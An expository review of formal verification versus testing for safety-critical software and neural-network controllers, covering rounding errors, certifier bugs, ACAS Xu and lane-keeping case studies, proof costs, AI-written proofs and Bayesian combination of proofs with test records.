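The absence of protocol bugs is impressive. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs. They found many such bugs among the known bugs of mature systems without proofs. But the 16 bugs they did find in the verified systems were serious. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong data, and one let a client slip extra commands into a request. Chapar's algorithms assumed a network that delivers every message, but the program used one that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from users of one server. The proof was correct, but it did not guarantee that the database would always return the latest data, as a customer might assume from the word "verified".

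Most of these bugs were in a few hundred lines of code or specification at the boundary between proved and unproved parts, so engineers know where to aim their tests. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this boundary that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure is weak evidence of how many new bugs the tools would catch, because the team designed them after finding these 16. They also caution against generalising from three prototypes, and did not look for bugs in the operating systems or the hardware.

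A study of compilers is a better comparison because it put verified and unverified programs through the same tests. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and co-authors (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was at fault. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers they tested, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. A few were in CompCert, in parts without a proof. After about six processor-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a case of wrong code. Paulson reads the evidence as suggesting that bugs do not turn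 up in verified code.

A neural network in a car also has boundaries of this kind. One program resizes and scales the camera image, another converts the trained network into a file, and a library runs that file on the car's processor. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, so the proof applies to the converted file and not the trained network. ONNX has no precise mathematical definition. The documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, only as an operation that takes an input and a filter and "computes the output", so readers have to find the details elsewhere. The verifier and the car's software could therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group has begun to draft a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. VNN-LIB, the usual language for writing properties, also lacks a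 formal definition, which makes it hard to check that a property means what its writer intended.

### Rounded numbers

Even if the conversion is perfect, the verifier and the car still work with different networks. The verifier proves a property of a network that calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A processor stores a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In double precision, a common format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The processor therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, and the order of a calculation changes its result:

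(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both lines equal 1. The same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million, in single precision, and at 2,048 in half precision, which engineers use to make networks faster.

Each neuron in a network may add up thousands of numbers. A graphics processor splits this work among many units and then combines their partial sums. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the processor handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next. Because the processor rounds as it adds, a change in order can make the same network give slightly different outputs for the same image. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that none of the leading verifiers they tested was sound for networks as deployed. Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because it would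 only describe the ideal network more exactly, and the car would still run the rounded one.

For an ordinary trained network the differences are usually tiny, and in principle a verifier could allow for them. A standard result in numerical analysis says that adding n numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For a neuron that adds 7,056 numbers, one for each value in the lane keeper's image, the error is at most 0.04 percent of the sum of their absolute values. A verifier could widen every neuron's range by this amount, and its bounds would then hold for every order of addition. But wider ranges make properties harder to prove, and the allowance is useless when large numbers cancel. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision it comes to about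 4, four times the true answer. A proof with no safety margin has no room for any allowance. The straight-line bound in the two-neuron example met its threshold of −0.5 exactly, so on its own it would not cover a rounded version of that network.

### Errors in the certifier

The program that issues certificates can itself have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier that relies on Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz bound L limits how fast the gap between two of a network's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose a network that reads digits gives an image 7 points for "3" and 4 points for "8", and L is 2. Moving the image by a distance of 1 can shrink the 3-point lead by at most 2, so the network still scores "3" above "8". If the same holds for every other digit, the certifier certifies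 the decision as robust for that distance.

This reasoning is valid only if L is an upper bound. Because of a bug, the certifier calculated values of L that were far too small for some networks. On a network that Tobler and colleagues built to demonstrate this, it certified 98.42 percent of 10,000 test digits as both correctly read and robust. They then found small changes that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified digits. Another bug made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, although the lead is then zero and the slightest change may alter the answer. In the last fault they describe, rounding turned L into 0 for networks with very small weights, as if no change to the input could affect the output. Even bug-free code would not have made the reasoning valid, because the certifier's method of estimating L does not guarantee an upper bound.

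Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The new program calculates with exact fractions, works out sound values of L once, and then uses them to check each output. Dafny has verified that the program certifies an output only if the output is robust, which rules out all of these faults. But the proof defines "robust" for a network that calculates with exact numbers, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some rounding problems remain. Trusting the certifier also depends partly on trusting Dafny, which brings back Abramson's question about how the verifier itself is checked.

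### Checks on the proof and the machine

Proof checking is a partial answer to Abramson. The verifier outputs its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. In the two-neuron example, the property was y ≥ −0.5. When y = 2·x2, the verifier supplies only the number 2, because multiplying the known fact x2 ≥ 0 by 2 gives y ≥ 0. When y = x1 + x2, it supplies 1 and 1, because adding x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 also gives y ≥ 0. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, then multiplies, adds and compares in exact fractions. It needs none of the complicated code that searched for the proof, so it can be short enough for people to read. Omri Isac and co-authors added proofs of this kind to a verifier called Marabou in 2022. Such proofs would help people check results like ACT's unusually high count of transformer proofs in the 2026 competition. A checker still confirms only the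 claim about the ideal network.

An engineer can deal with rounding by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as 65,536ths. Addition then gives the same result in any order, provided the total does not grow too large for the format, and each multiplication rounds by a limited amount. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to make verification sound in practice. They also suggest making the processor add in a fixed order and having the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding rules. But the proof then depends on all of those details, so a new processor or an updated library may invalidate it.

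Engineers can also test the finished software on the processor that will run it. They feed the same images to the car's computer and to the copy of the network that the verifier analysed, and compare the outputs. If the proof leaves a margin of 0.01 in the steering command, the two outputs should never differ by more than that. If engineers find no larger difference in 2,995 independent comparisons, they can be 95 percent confident that such differences affect fewer than one image in 1,000, by the same calculation used for failure rates. The overall claim then rests partly on statistics. But the comparison can also reveal problems other than rounding errors. For example, if the camera software supplies red, green and blue in a different order from the one the verifier assumed, the outputs will probably disagree on the first few images.

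### The effect of the word "certified"

Even if all these checks succeed, readers could still misunderstand the result. Cullen and colleagues blame terms such as "certified guarantee" and "certified defense", which suggest that a system has become more secure. This false sense of security is behind their worry about "security theater", and it is risky because the usual certificates are unlikely to cover an image that someone has rotated or shifted. They add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which changes are not worth trying, so developers should share certificates only with people they trust.

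They go further and argue that only the absence of a certificate currently gives reliable information. This is too strong, since a robust decision can lack a certificate when the bounds are loose. A certificate is also useful if other evidence shows that the original image was genuine and the network classified it correctly, because the answer then stays correct for every small change that preserves the image's meaning.

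An experiment could test whether the word "proof" makes readers careless. Two groups of safety assessors would receive the same safety case, with one result labelled "proof" for one group and "bound calculated under the following assumptions" for the other. The experimenter would compare how many further tests each group asked for. The designers of the Euclid language did leave out a precaution because they expected verification to make it unnecessary, but that is a single case, and it concerns the people who built the system rather than people who read about it.

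### Proofs for advanced AI

A similar dispute has arisen over proposals to prove that very capable AI systems are safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification within the model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

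Critics reply, as Fetzer did, that the proof applies to the model and not to the world. They point out that engineers formally verified software for the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely. One proposed use of proof is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Critics argue that to predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would harm people, its designers would have to simulate the human body in far more detail than biologists can. AI can make proving much faster, but that does not give the designers a detailed enough model of the body.

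Defenders answer that this objection attacks a more ambitious claim than theirs. A synthesiser could provably refuse to make anything on a list of known pathogens, and designing it would not require simulating anyone's body. This is a fair reply, and the narrower proof would be worth having. But it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so calling the synthesiser "provably safe" would overstate what had been proved.

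### Trusting tests too much

People can be just as overconfident about tests. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote in one of the 1979 letters that adequate testing can always find serious programming errors. The bug records of widely used compilers suggest otherwise. Paulson thinks the comparison with test-driving a car misleads people. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict fairly well how a car will handle a steep hill or bad weather. Software can work well and still fail under one specific condition, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

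De Millo and colleagues argued against verification on the grounds that changing a single bit can wreck a program. This sensitivity counts at least as strongly against relying on tests. If nearby inputs can lead to completely different behaviour, passing a test is weak evidence about the inputs around it, whereas a proof covers every input in its set. Neural networks are a mixed case. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, but they can change so steeply that a tiny alteration to an image reverses the decision.

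Test results are also easy to misread. "No failures in 2,995 trips" may sound like a system that doesn't fail, but a system that fails once in 1,000 trips has a 5 percent chance of producing the same record. The risk of misreading them grows if a developer tests many versions and reports only the best. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the lane keeper for 2,995 trips each, and each version fails once in 1,000 trips. On average, one of the 20 will finish without a failure. An assessor who sees only that version's record in the safety case cannot tell it apart from the record of a much safer car.

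## What happens when both methods are applied to the same system?

Researchers seldom run proofs and tests on the same controller and compare the results. Two teams have done so for controllers described earlier, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the lane keeper. In both studies the results sometimes disagreed, usually because the two methods were used to answer different questions.

### Collision avoidance

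ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers first worked out the best advice for every situation and stored it in a large table. Engineers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the memory. Once a second, the system selects a network based on the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. That network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and advises the unmanned aircraft to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

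Most proofs about these networks are open-loop, so they cover the advice at only one moment. One property, for example, requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Several verifiers can now settle all the usual problems of this kind, but that turn alone doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on their speeds and on the advice over the next minute or two. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore asked whether the networks prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

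The test conditions are as easy as possible for the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. Any collision under these conditions is therefore caused by the networks, not by noise or a slow response.

Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advice, and whether the altitude difference is changing.
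2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on every grid point, and discard the states in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system switches on.

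If no states remain for any group, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a chain of states reaches the outer range, it describes an encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter on the original networks, without rounding the inputs, to see whether the collision still occurs.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the networks turned the aircraft back into danger when it was already moving out of the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind, where the number for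 its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

They also ran random simulations under the same favourable assumptions. Each one started just outside the system's range, with every speed and direction equally likely. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for level flight and another 100 for encounters where the altitude difference was changing.

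| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of near collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by working backwards | 882 | 964 |

*Random simulation and backward search on the same networks, from Bak and Tran.*

For level flight, simulation also exposed the fault, so a team with only a simulator would have known that something was wrong. Batches averaged 17 near collisions, so any batch was almost certain to contain at least one, and a single near collision refutes the claim that the networks always keep the aircraft apart.

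With changing altitude, about 93 batches in 100 would contain no near collision. By the 3/p rule, a clean batch supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at most two such encounters in a million end in a near collision. The claim would be true, since the actual rate was about five in 100 million, but the networks would still have the fault.

The simulations were also a poor guide to the cause. In the simulated level-flight collisions, the aircraft flew at an average of 133 feet per second (91 miles an hour) and the intruder at 998 (680 miles an hour). No intruder in these collisions flew slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390. An engineer who had only the simulations would naturally conclude that the system fails only when a fast jet meets a slow drone, and might then restrict the system to aircraft faster than 500 feet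 per second. The 300 million simulations would have contained no evidence against that limit, yet collisions like the one at 964 feet per second would still have been possible.

However, sampling every speed and direction equally is a weak form of testing. A danger zone 1,000 feet wide takes up less than one degree of a full circle when seen from 60,760 feet away, so only about one random encounter in 380 starts on a collision course. Nearly all the computing time went into simulating aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Multilevel splitting would suit this problem much better, since the closest distance between the aircraft is an obvious measure of how close a run came to failing. Bak and Tran compared their method only with plain sampling.

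Uniform sampling doesn't measure the risk in service either, because real aircraft don't meet at random speeds and angles. An earlier evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters based on actual manoeuvres, with sensor noise, and put the chance of a near collision at about one in 10,000. That figure is closer to what an operator needs, but it cannot show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions. Evaluators also usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the networks turned the aircraft back. Such a collision would refute a claim that the system never makes an encounter worse, though not a claim that it reduces risk overall.

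Bak and Tran did prove one version safe. When they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision. No amount of random simulation could establish this. However, the result applies to few unmanned aircraft, because those speeds are 680 to 820 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises. The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a collision could in principle fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could close this gap.

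The proof also applies only if the software rounds the network's inputs, to 250 feet for position and 50 feet per second for speed. A manufacturer could build that rounding into the aircraft, but the advice would be somewhat worse. The system would then behave like a large table, and the proof would only require running the network, whatever its size or design, on each entry. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certifiers. But like other exhaustive checks on a grid, it is impractical for camera images.

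Better methods have greatly reduced the computation such proofs need. An earlier team used 227 hours of processor time to prove a simpler relative of ACAS Xu safe for one fixed pair of speeds. Bak and Tran analysed the larger networks at the same two speeds in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours at most. The earlier method tracks ranges of states forwards and overestimates them, so a collision it reports may not be real.

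### Steering in fog and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues compared proofs and simulated drives in 16 cases. They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. They drove each network for three laps in all four conditions and calculated how far each condition could shift the network's steering.

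The verifier issued nine certificates, but the four for clear weather are vacuous. The calculation measures how much a disturbance changes the steering compared with a clear image, and a clear image differs from itself by nothing. The other 12 cases came out as follows:

| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
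| Highway | All four conditions | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial | All four conditions | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

*The car's largest distance from the lane centre when driven, and the verifier's verdict, from Ghalan and colleagues. The car leaves its lane at 0.67 m.*

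The two methods agreed in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the verifier did not certify the network, although the car stayed in its lane. It never certified a network whose car then left the lane.

Ten out of 12 is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that a network can handle the conditions it trained on and no others gets 11 right without any calculation. Ghalan and colleagues also verified the networks trained on all four conditions only after those networks had passed every drive, so half the driving results in the table were bound to be passes.

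The safety threshold depends on driving results too. If a steering error of δ lasts for T seconds, the car moves sideways by

y = v²T²δ/(2L)

where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees, or 1.2 percent of the steering limit, moves the car 0.67 metres and out of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds by looking at the highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane. The agreement on the highway is therefore partly a matter of fitting. They did check that the highway verdicts stay the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, which changes the threshold by a factor of almost three, and they used the same value on the arterial road without refitting it. The arterial results are the fairer test, and there the verdicts agree in four cases out of six.

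They also used the drives to decide what to calculate. They first compared the threshold with the shift on the worst image of the route, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly, so they switched to the average shift over the route. In that average, however, a shift to the left in one corner can cancel a shift to the right in another. The images are also 1.6 seconds apart, so an error in only one or two of them may last long enough to push the car out of its lane.

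This may explain an odd result on the arterial road. For the network trained on clear images, the average shift was only 0.69 of the threshold in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. A check at full strength alone would have certified both cases, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The verifier certified neither because it checked every strength. The worst fog was at 41 percent of full strength, where the shift was 1.01 times the threshold, and the worst low sun was at 60 percent, where it was 1.87 times.

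Intermediate strengths can be worse because a network's response need not grow steadily with the disturbance. Light fog might hide one lane marking and pull the steering to one side, while thick fog hides both and the errors balance. In these two cases, the verifier's verdict was right, but the peak behind it, at 41 or 60 percent strength, cannot have driven the car off the road. The laps that failed were at full strength, where the calculated shift was within the threshold. They therefore do not support Ghalan and colleagues' conclusion that the failure was "between the test cases the whole time".

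The intermediate fog strengths may still be dangerous, but nobody has run driving tests at those strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues leave this to future work. The simulator can produce thinner fog, so the test would be easy to run. It would also show whether real intermediate fog affects the network in the same way as a blend of a clear image and a foggy one. Fog images that look similar can affect the network differently. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

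In the two cases where the car drove cleanly without a certificate, the methods disagree because of the specification. A simulated drive keeps the fog at one strength throughout. The verifier lets the strength change at every camera position, about every 14 metres, and searches for the combination that pushes the steering furthest in one direction. For the network trained on all four conditions, it found combinations that shift the steering by 1.18 times the threshold in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues confirmed that these combinations do shift the network's steering by that much, so the missing certificates are not a result of loose bounds, and no sound verifier could have issued them.

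Whether the refusals are useful depends on what the safety case claims. Real fog comes in patches, but it is very unlikely to thicken and thin every 14 metres in exactly the worst pattern. If the claim is that the car tolerates any uniform fog, the refusal is irrelevant, because no single fog strength exceeded the threshold. However, some independent evidence suggests that fog on this road is a real difficulty. The car came within 8 centimetres of leaving its lane, and when Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks and held them to a stricter standard, none passed. No comparable evidence supports the refusal at night, when the car never strayed more than 0.30 metres.

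The verifier certified the network for low sun, yet the car used up its whole margin of 0.67 metres in that case, more than in either of the cases that the verifier refused. The certificate limits only the shift that low sun adds to the network's steering. It doesn't cover the error that already takes the car 0.40 metres from the centre in clear weather. Someone who read only the verdicts would think that the network was safer in low sun than at night, but the drives suggest the opposite.

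### What each method costs

In the steering study, bounding a case took about as much computing time as driving it. Reducing the computation used for verification can lead to a wrong verdict. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of strengths into 16 pieces and bounded each separately. With only four pieces, one bound was too loose and came out at 1.07 times the threshold.

Preparing the proof took more work than running it. Ghalan and colleagues had to describe each disturbance with one number, pair every clear image with a disturbed one from exactly the same position, and train networks small enough for the verifier to handle. Their proof could not cover rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that no single number captures, whereas a tester can drive in simulated rain by changing a setting.

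Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes the same difference from the viewpoint of a company that sells proofs. A few tests soon find a few bugs, and a few more will probably find more, whereas formal methods require specifications, training and sometimes new tools before a client sees any benefit. Reliable figures on the cost of proofs are scarce. According to the essay *please measure verification burden*, project managers have cared about this cost for decades but still rely mostly on anecdotes.

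One of the few detailed records comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns the crew of a British naval ship when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to take off or land. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) describe how the developers wrote the specification in a mathematical notation called Z and produced about 150 proofs about it. They then proved properties of the safety-critical code and showed that none of the code could fail through errors such as division by zero. The whole project took 19 person-years. An earlier account, *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), gives the share of faults and effort for each phase:

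| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16 | 2.5 |
| Unit tests (single parts of the program) | 16 | 25 |
| Integration tests | 1 | 1 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5 | 4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5 | 1.5 |

*Checking phases of the SHOLIS project, from King and colleagues (1999). Design, coding and management account for the rest.*

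The proofs about the specification found as many faults as the unit tests with a tenth of the effort. The 1999 figures include every error that needed a correction, even clerical ones. The 2000 paper uses a stricter definition of a fault, which leaves 330, and again finds that these proofs were the most efficient phase.

The proofs had the advantage of coming first, when the easy faults were still there to find. King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, and they say that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive. Three of the four authors also worked for the company that wrote the software and owned the proof tools. But the order of the phases doesn't explain everything. While two engineers wrote the proofs, another team spent a similar amount of effort studying the same specification to prepare system tests. The engineers found 50 faults in the specification,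 and the test team found four.

Proofs and tests also found different faults. Unit and integration tests revealed mistakes in two small but critical calculations that involved rounding, which the proof tools could not reason about. System tests often revealed that the requirements were wrong. The proofs about the code mostly found errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances, but one error was serious, and the developers could reproduce it by pressing a few buttons once they understood it.

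The SHOLIS results transfer poorly to neural networks. King and colleagues think that the proofs exposed so many faults because writing them required a deep understanding of the specification. In several cases, an engineer noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour even though the proof succeeded. A neural network verifier runs unattended, so nobody gains a similar understanding of the network. The equivalent benefit comes earlier, when engineers decide what property to prove and which inputs it should cover.

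In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) propose using a proof for only one part of the safety case. They divide an automated car into components that sense, plan and act, and give each a precise requirement. For example, the sensing component must estimate a pedestrian's position within a fixed error. The proof shows that the car never hits a pedestrian if every component meets its requirement and pedestrians move no faster than an assumed speed. This saves engineers the reviews and tests they would otherwise need to check that the component requirements are enough to make the car safe. Engineers still have to test how often each component meets its requirement.

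Most of the saving would come from the sensing component, the part most likely to contain a neural network. Its requirement covers only the accuracy of its estimates, so engineers can check it on recorded drives without a complete car. If they change the braking software, they can reuse the recordings, whereas they would have to repeat tests of the whole car. Krook and colleagues did not measure any savings. Their component models are deliberately simple, and they call for case studies on complex systems. They also warn that a component's requirement may be very hard to verify, which could force an expensive redesign.

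The work each method requires changes again when developers retrain a network. *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, an essay about ordinary software, expresses the hope that verifying each new version will be relatively cheap after a large initial investment, and predicts that lower cost will matter more than fewer defects. Cheap re-verification is plausible for a small controller. With the tool Bak and Tran built, repeating the same restricted proof for a retrained collision-avoidance network would take about half an hour of computing. Statistical tests need a full set of new trips for each version.

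Proofs have another advantage when developers retrain a network on the failures they find. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest retraining on a verifier's counterexamples. If the verifier then proves the property for the new network, the retraining doesn't weaken the proof, because it covers the whole input set. A test that developers have trained on is much weaker evidence. But retraining can also make a proof fail for no obvious reason, as the large differences between otherwise identical digit-reading networks showed. The developers then need more than the half hour, because they have to find out whether the new network is unsafe or merely harder to verify.

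### Software proofs written by AI

The main argument against verifying ordinary software has long been the labour of writing proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, runs to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. Language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any false step, so nobody has to trust the model. For reasons like these, Kleppmann expected in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

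Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its language model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs build on existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. For each of the 239 tests, Claude proved that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system.

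This is another direct comparison of the two methods, because OSS-Fuzz, Google's large fuzz-testing programme, already covered the libraries. Fuzzing had checked that the programs didn't crash on the inputs tried, and the proofs extended this to all inputs below the limit. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Comparing the 123 libraries with the 20 person-years spent on seL4 exaggerates the gain, however, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the new proofs show only that the programs don't crash, not that they return correct answers.

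Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. In their example, an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have a model express a piece of software in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

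Making proofs about code easier to produce does not automatically make proofs about neural networks easier, because the difficult part is different. Suppose the last line of a conventional steering program reduces any command above 10 degrees to 10 degrees. A proof that the command never exceeds 10 degrees needs only that line, not the thousands of others. In most programs the reason a property holds is harder to find, but there usually is one, because a programmer had some reason to expect the code to work. Experts took years to find such reasons and write them down, and a language model can now do that work.

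A network trained to imitate the same program has no such line. Thousands of weights that nobody chose may together keep its output below 10 degrees, and there may be no short explanation to find. The verifier already searches through bounds and cases without human help, so replacing human labour saves little and doesn't reduce the number of cases. Ghalan and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that the proof assistants behind seL4 work on explicit rules and that deep learning needs a different approach.

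Claude proved that the libraries don't crash, but proving the same for a network would also be of little use. That requirement is meaningful for almost any program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each library. A typical network performs a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, so the danger is usually a wrong steering command rather than a crash. AI-written proofs don't define which steering commands are wrong for a given camera image.

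AI can still reduce the effort of verifying a network indirectly. Coding assistants can help build verifiers, as one did with Vibecheck, and better verification algorithms could make every proof about a network easier. Engineers can also add a conventional line of code after the network to cut off commands above 10 degrees, and that line is easy to verify. The same approach cannot guarantee that the car stays in its lane, because the right command depends on the camera image. Much of the software around a network is ordinary code too, including the programs that resize the image, load the weights and pass the command to the steering. Most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems were in connecting code of this kind, so proofs that take little effort would be useful there.

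## How can proofs and tests be combined into one safety claim?

Suppose engineers have proved that the code around the lane keeper's network is correct, but have only a test record for the network itself. Their safety case has to combine the proof and the test record into one claim about the car. The two cannot be combined directly, because only the test record concerns a probability. One way to combine them is to accept that proved code can still fail, and to estimate the probability that it never will.

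### Possible perfection

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) develops this idea, which Littlewood had introduced, under the name possible perfection. A component is perfect if it will never fail. Perfection is stricter than correctness, because a correct program may meet a specification that leaves out something vital. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor might be 99 percent sure. That figure can be read as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable engineers might have written for the same task with the same methods.

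A perfect component fails on no demands, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) cannot exceed the probability that a component is imperfect, even if an imperfect component would fail every time. A 1 percent chance of imperfection therefore bounds the pfd at 0.01. That bound alone hardly justifies a proof, since about 300 failure-free tests support it at 95 percent confidence. The chance that a component is perfect is much more useful when combined with test results or when the component is paired with another.

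### One component with a proof and a test record

Suppose a proof persuades an assessor that a component is perfect with probability 0.9, and that otherwise its pfd is 10⁻³. Before any tests, the expected pfd is 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The component then passes 3,000 tests. A perfect component always would, and an imperfect one would do so with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability of imperfection falls to

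(0.1 × 0.05)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0055

and the expected pfd to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who began with a probability of 0.5 would end at 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

These figures are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that we know the pfd of an imperfect component. On that assumption, about 11,600 failure-free tests would bring the expected pfd down to 10⁻⁹. This is because the tests quickly make a pfd of 10⁻³ implausible, and the assumption excludes faults that cause failures less often.

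Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a more careful method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only part of a prior belief, such as the 0.9 probability of perfection, and the method fills in the rest in the way that gives the worst result. In the example, a pfd of 0.1 would almost certainly have shown up in 3,000 tests, and a pfd of 10⁻⁹ would hardly matter. The worst value is near 1/3,000, which is low enough to have a fair chance of going undetected in the tests but high enough to be dangerous. With that value, the expected pfd is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

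| Prior probability of perfection | Expected pfd after 3,000 tests, if an imperfect component's pfd is 10⁻³ | Expected pfd after 3,000 tests, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

*An invented example; no test fails.*

The worst-case column shows how many tests a proof can replace. An assessor who starts with a 0.9 probability of perfection reaches a bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ after 3,000 failure-free tests, while one who starts at 0.5 needs about 21,000. A proof that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore replaces about 18,000 tests at that bound. An assessor who rules out perfection and has no other prior belief gets no useful bound from this method, because the worst case is then a prior that is certain the pfd is very high, and test results cannot change that prior.

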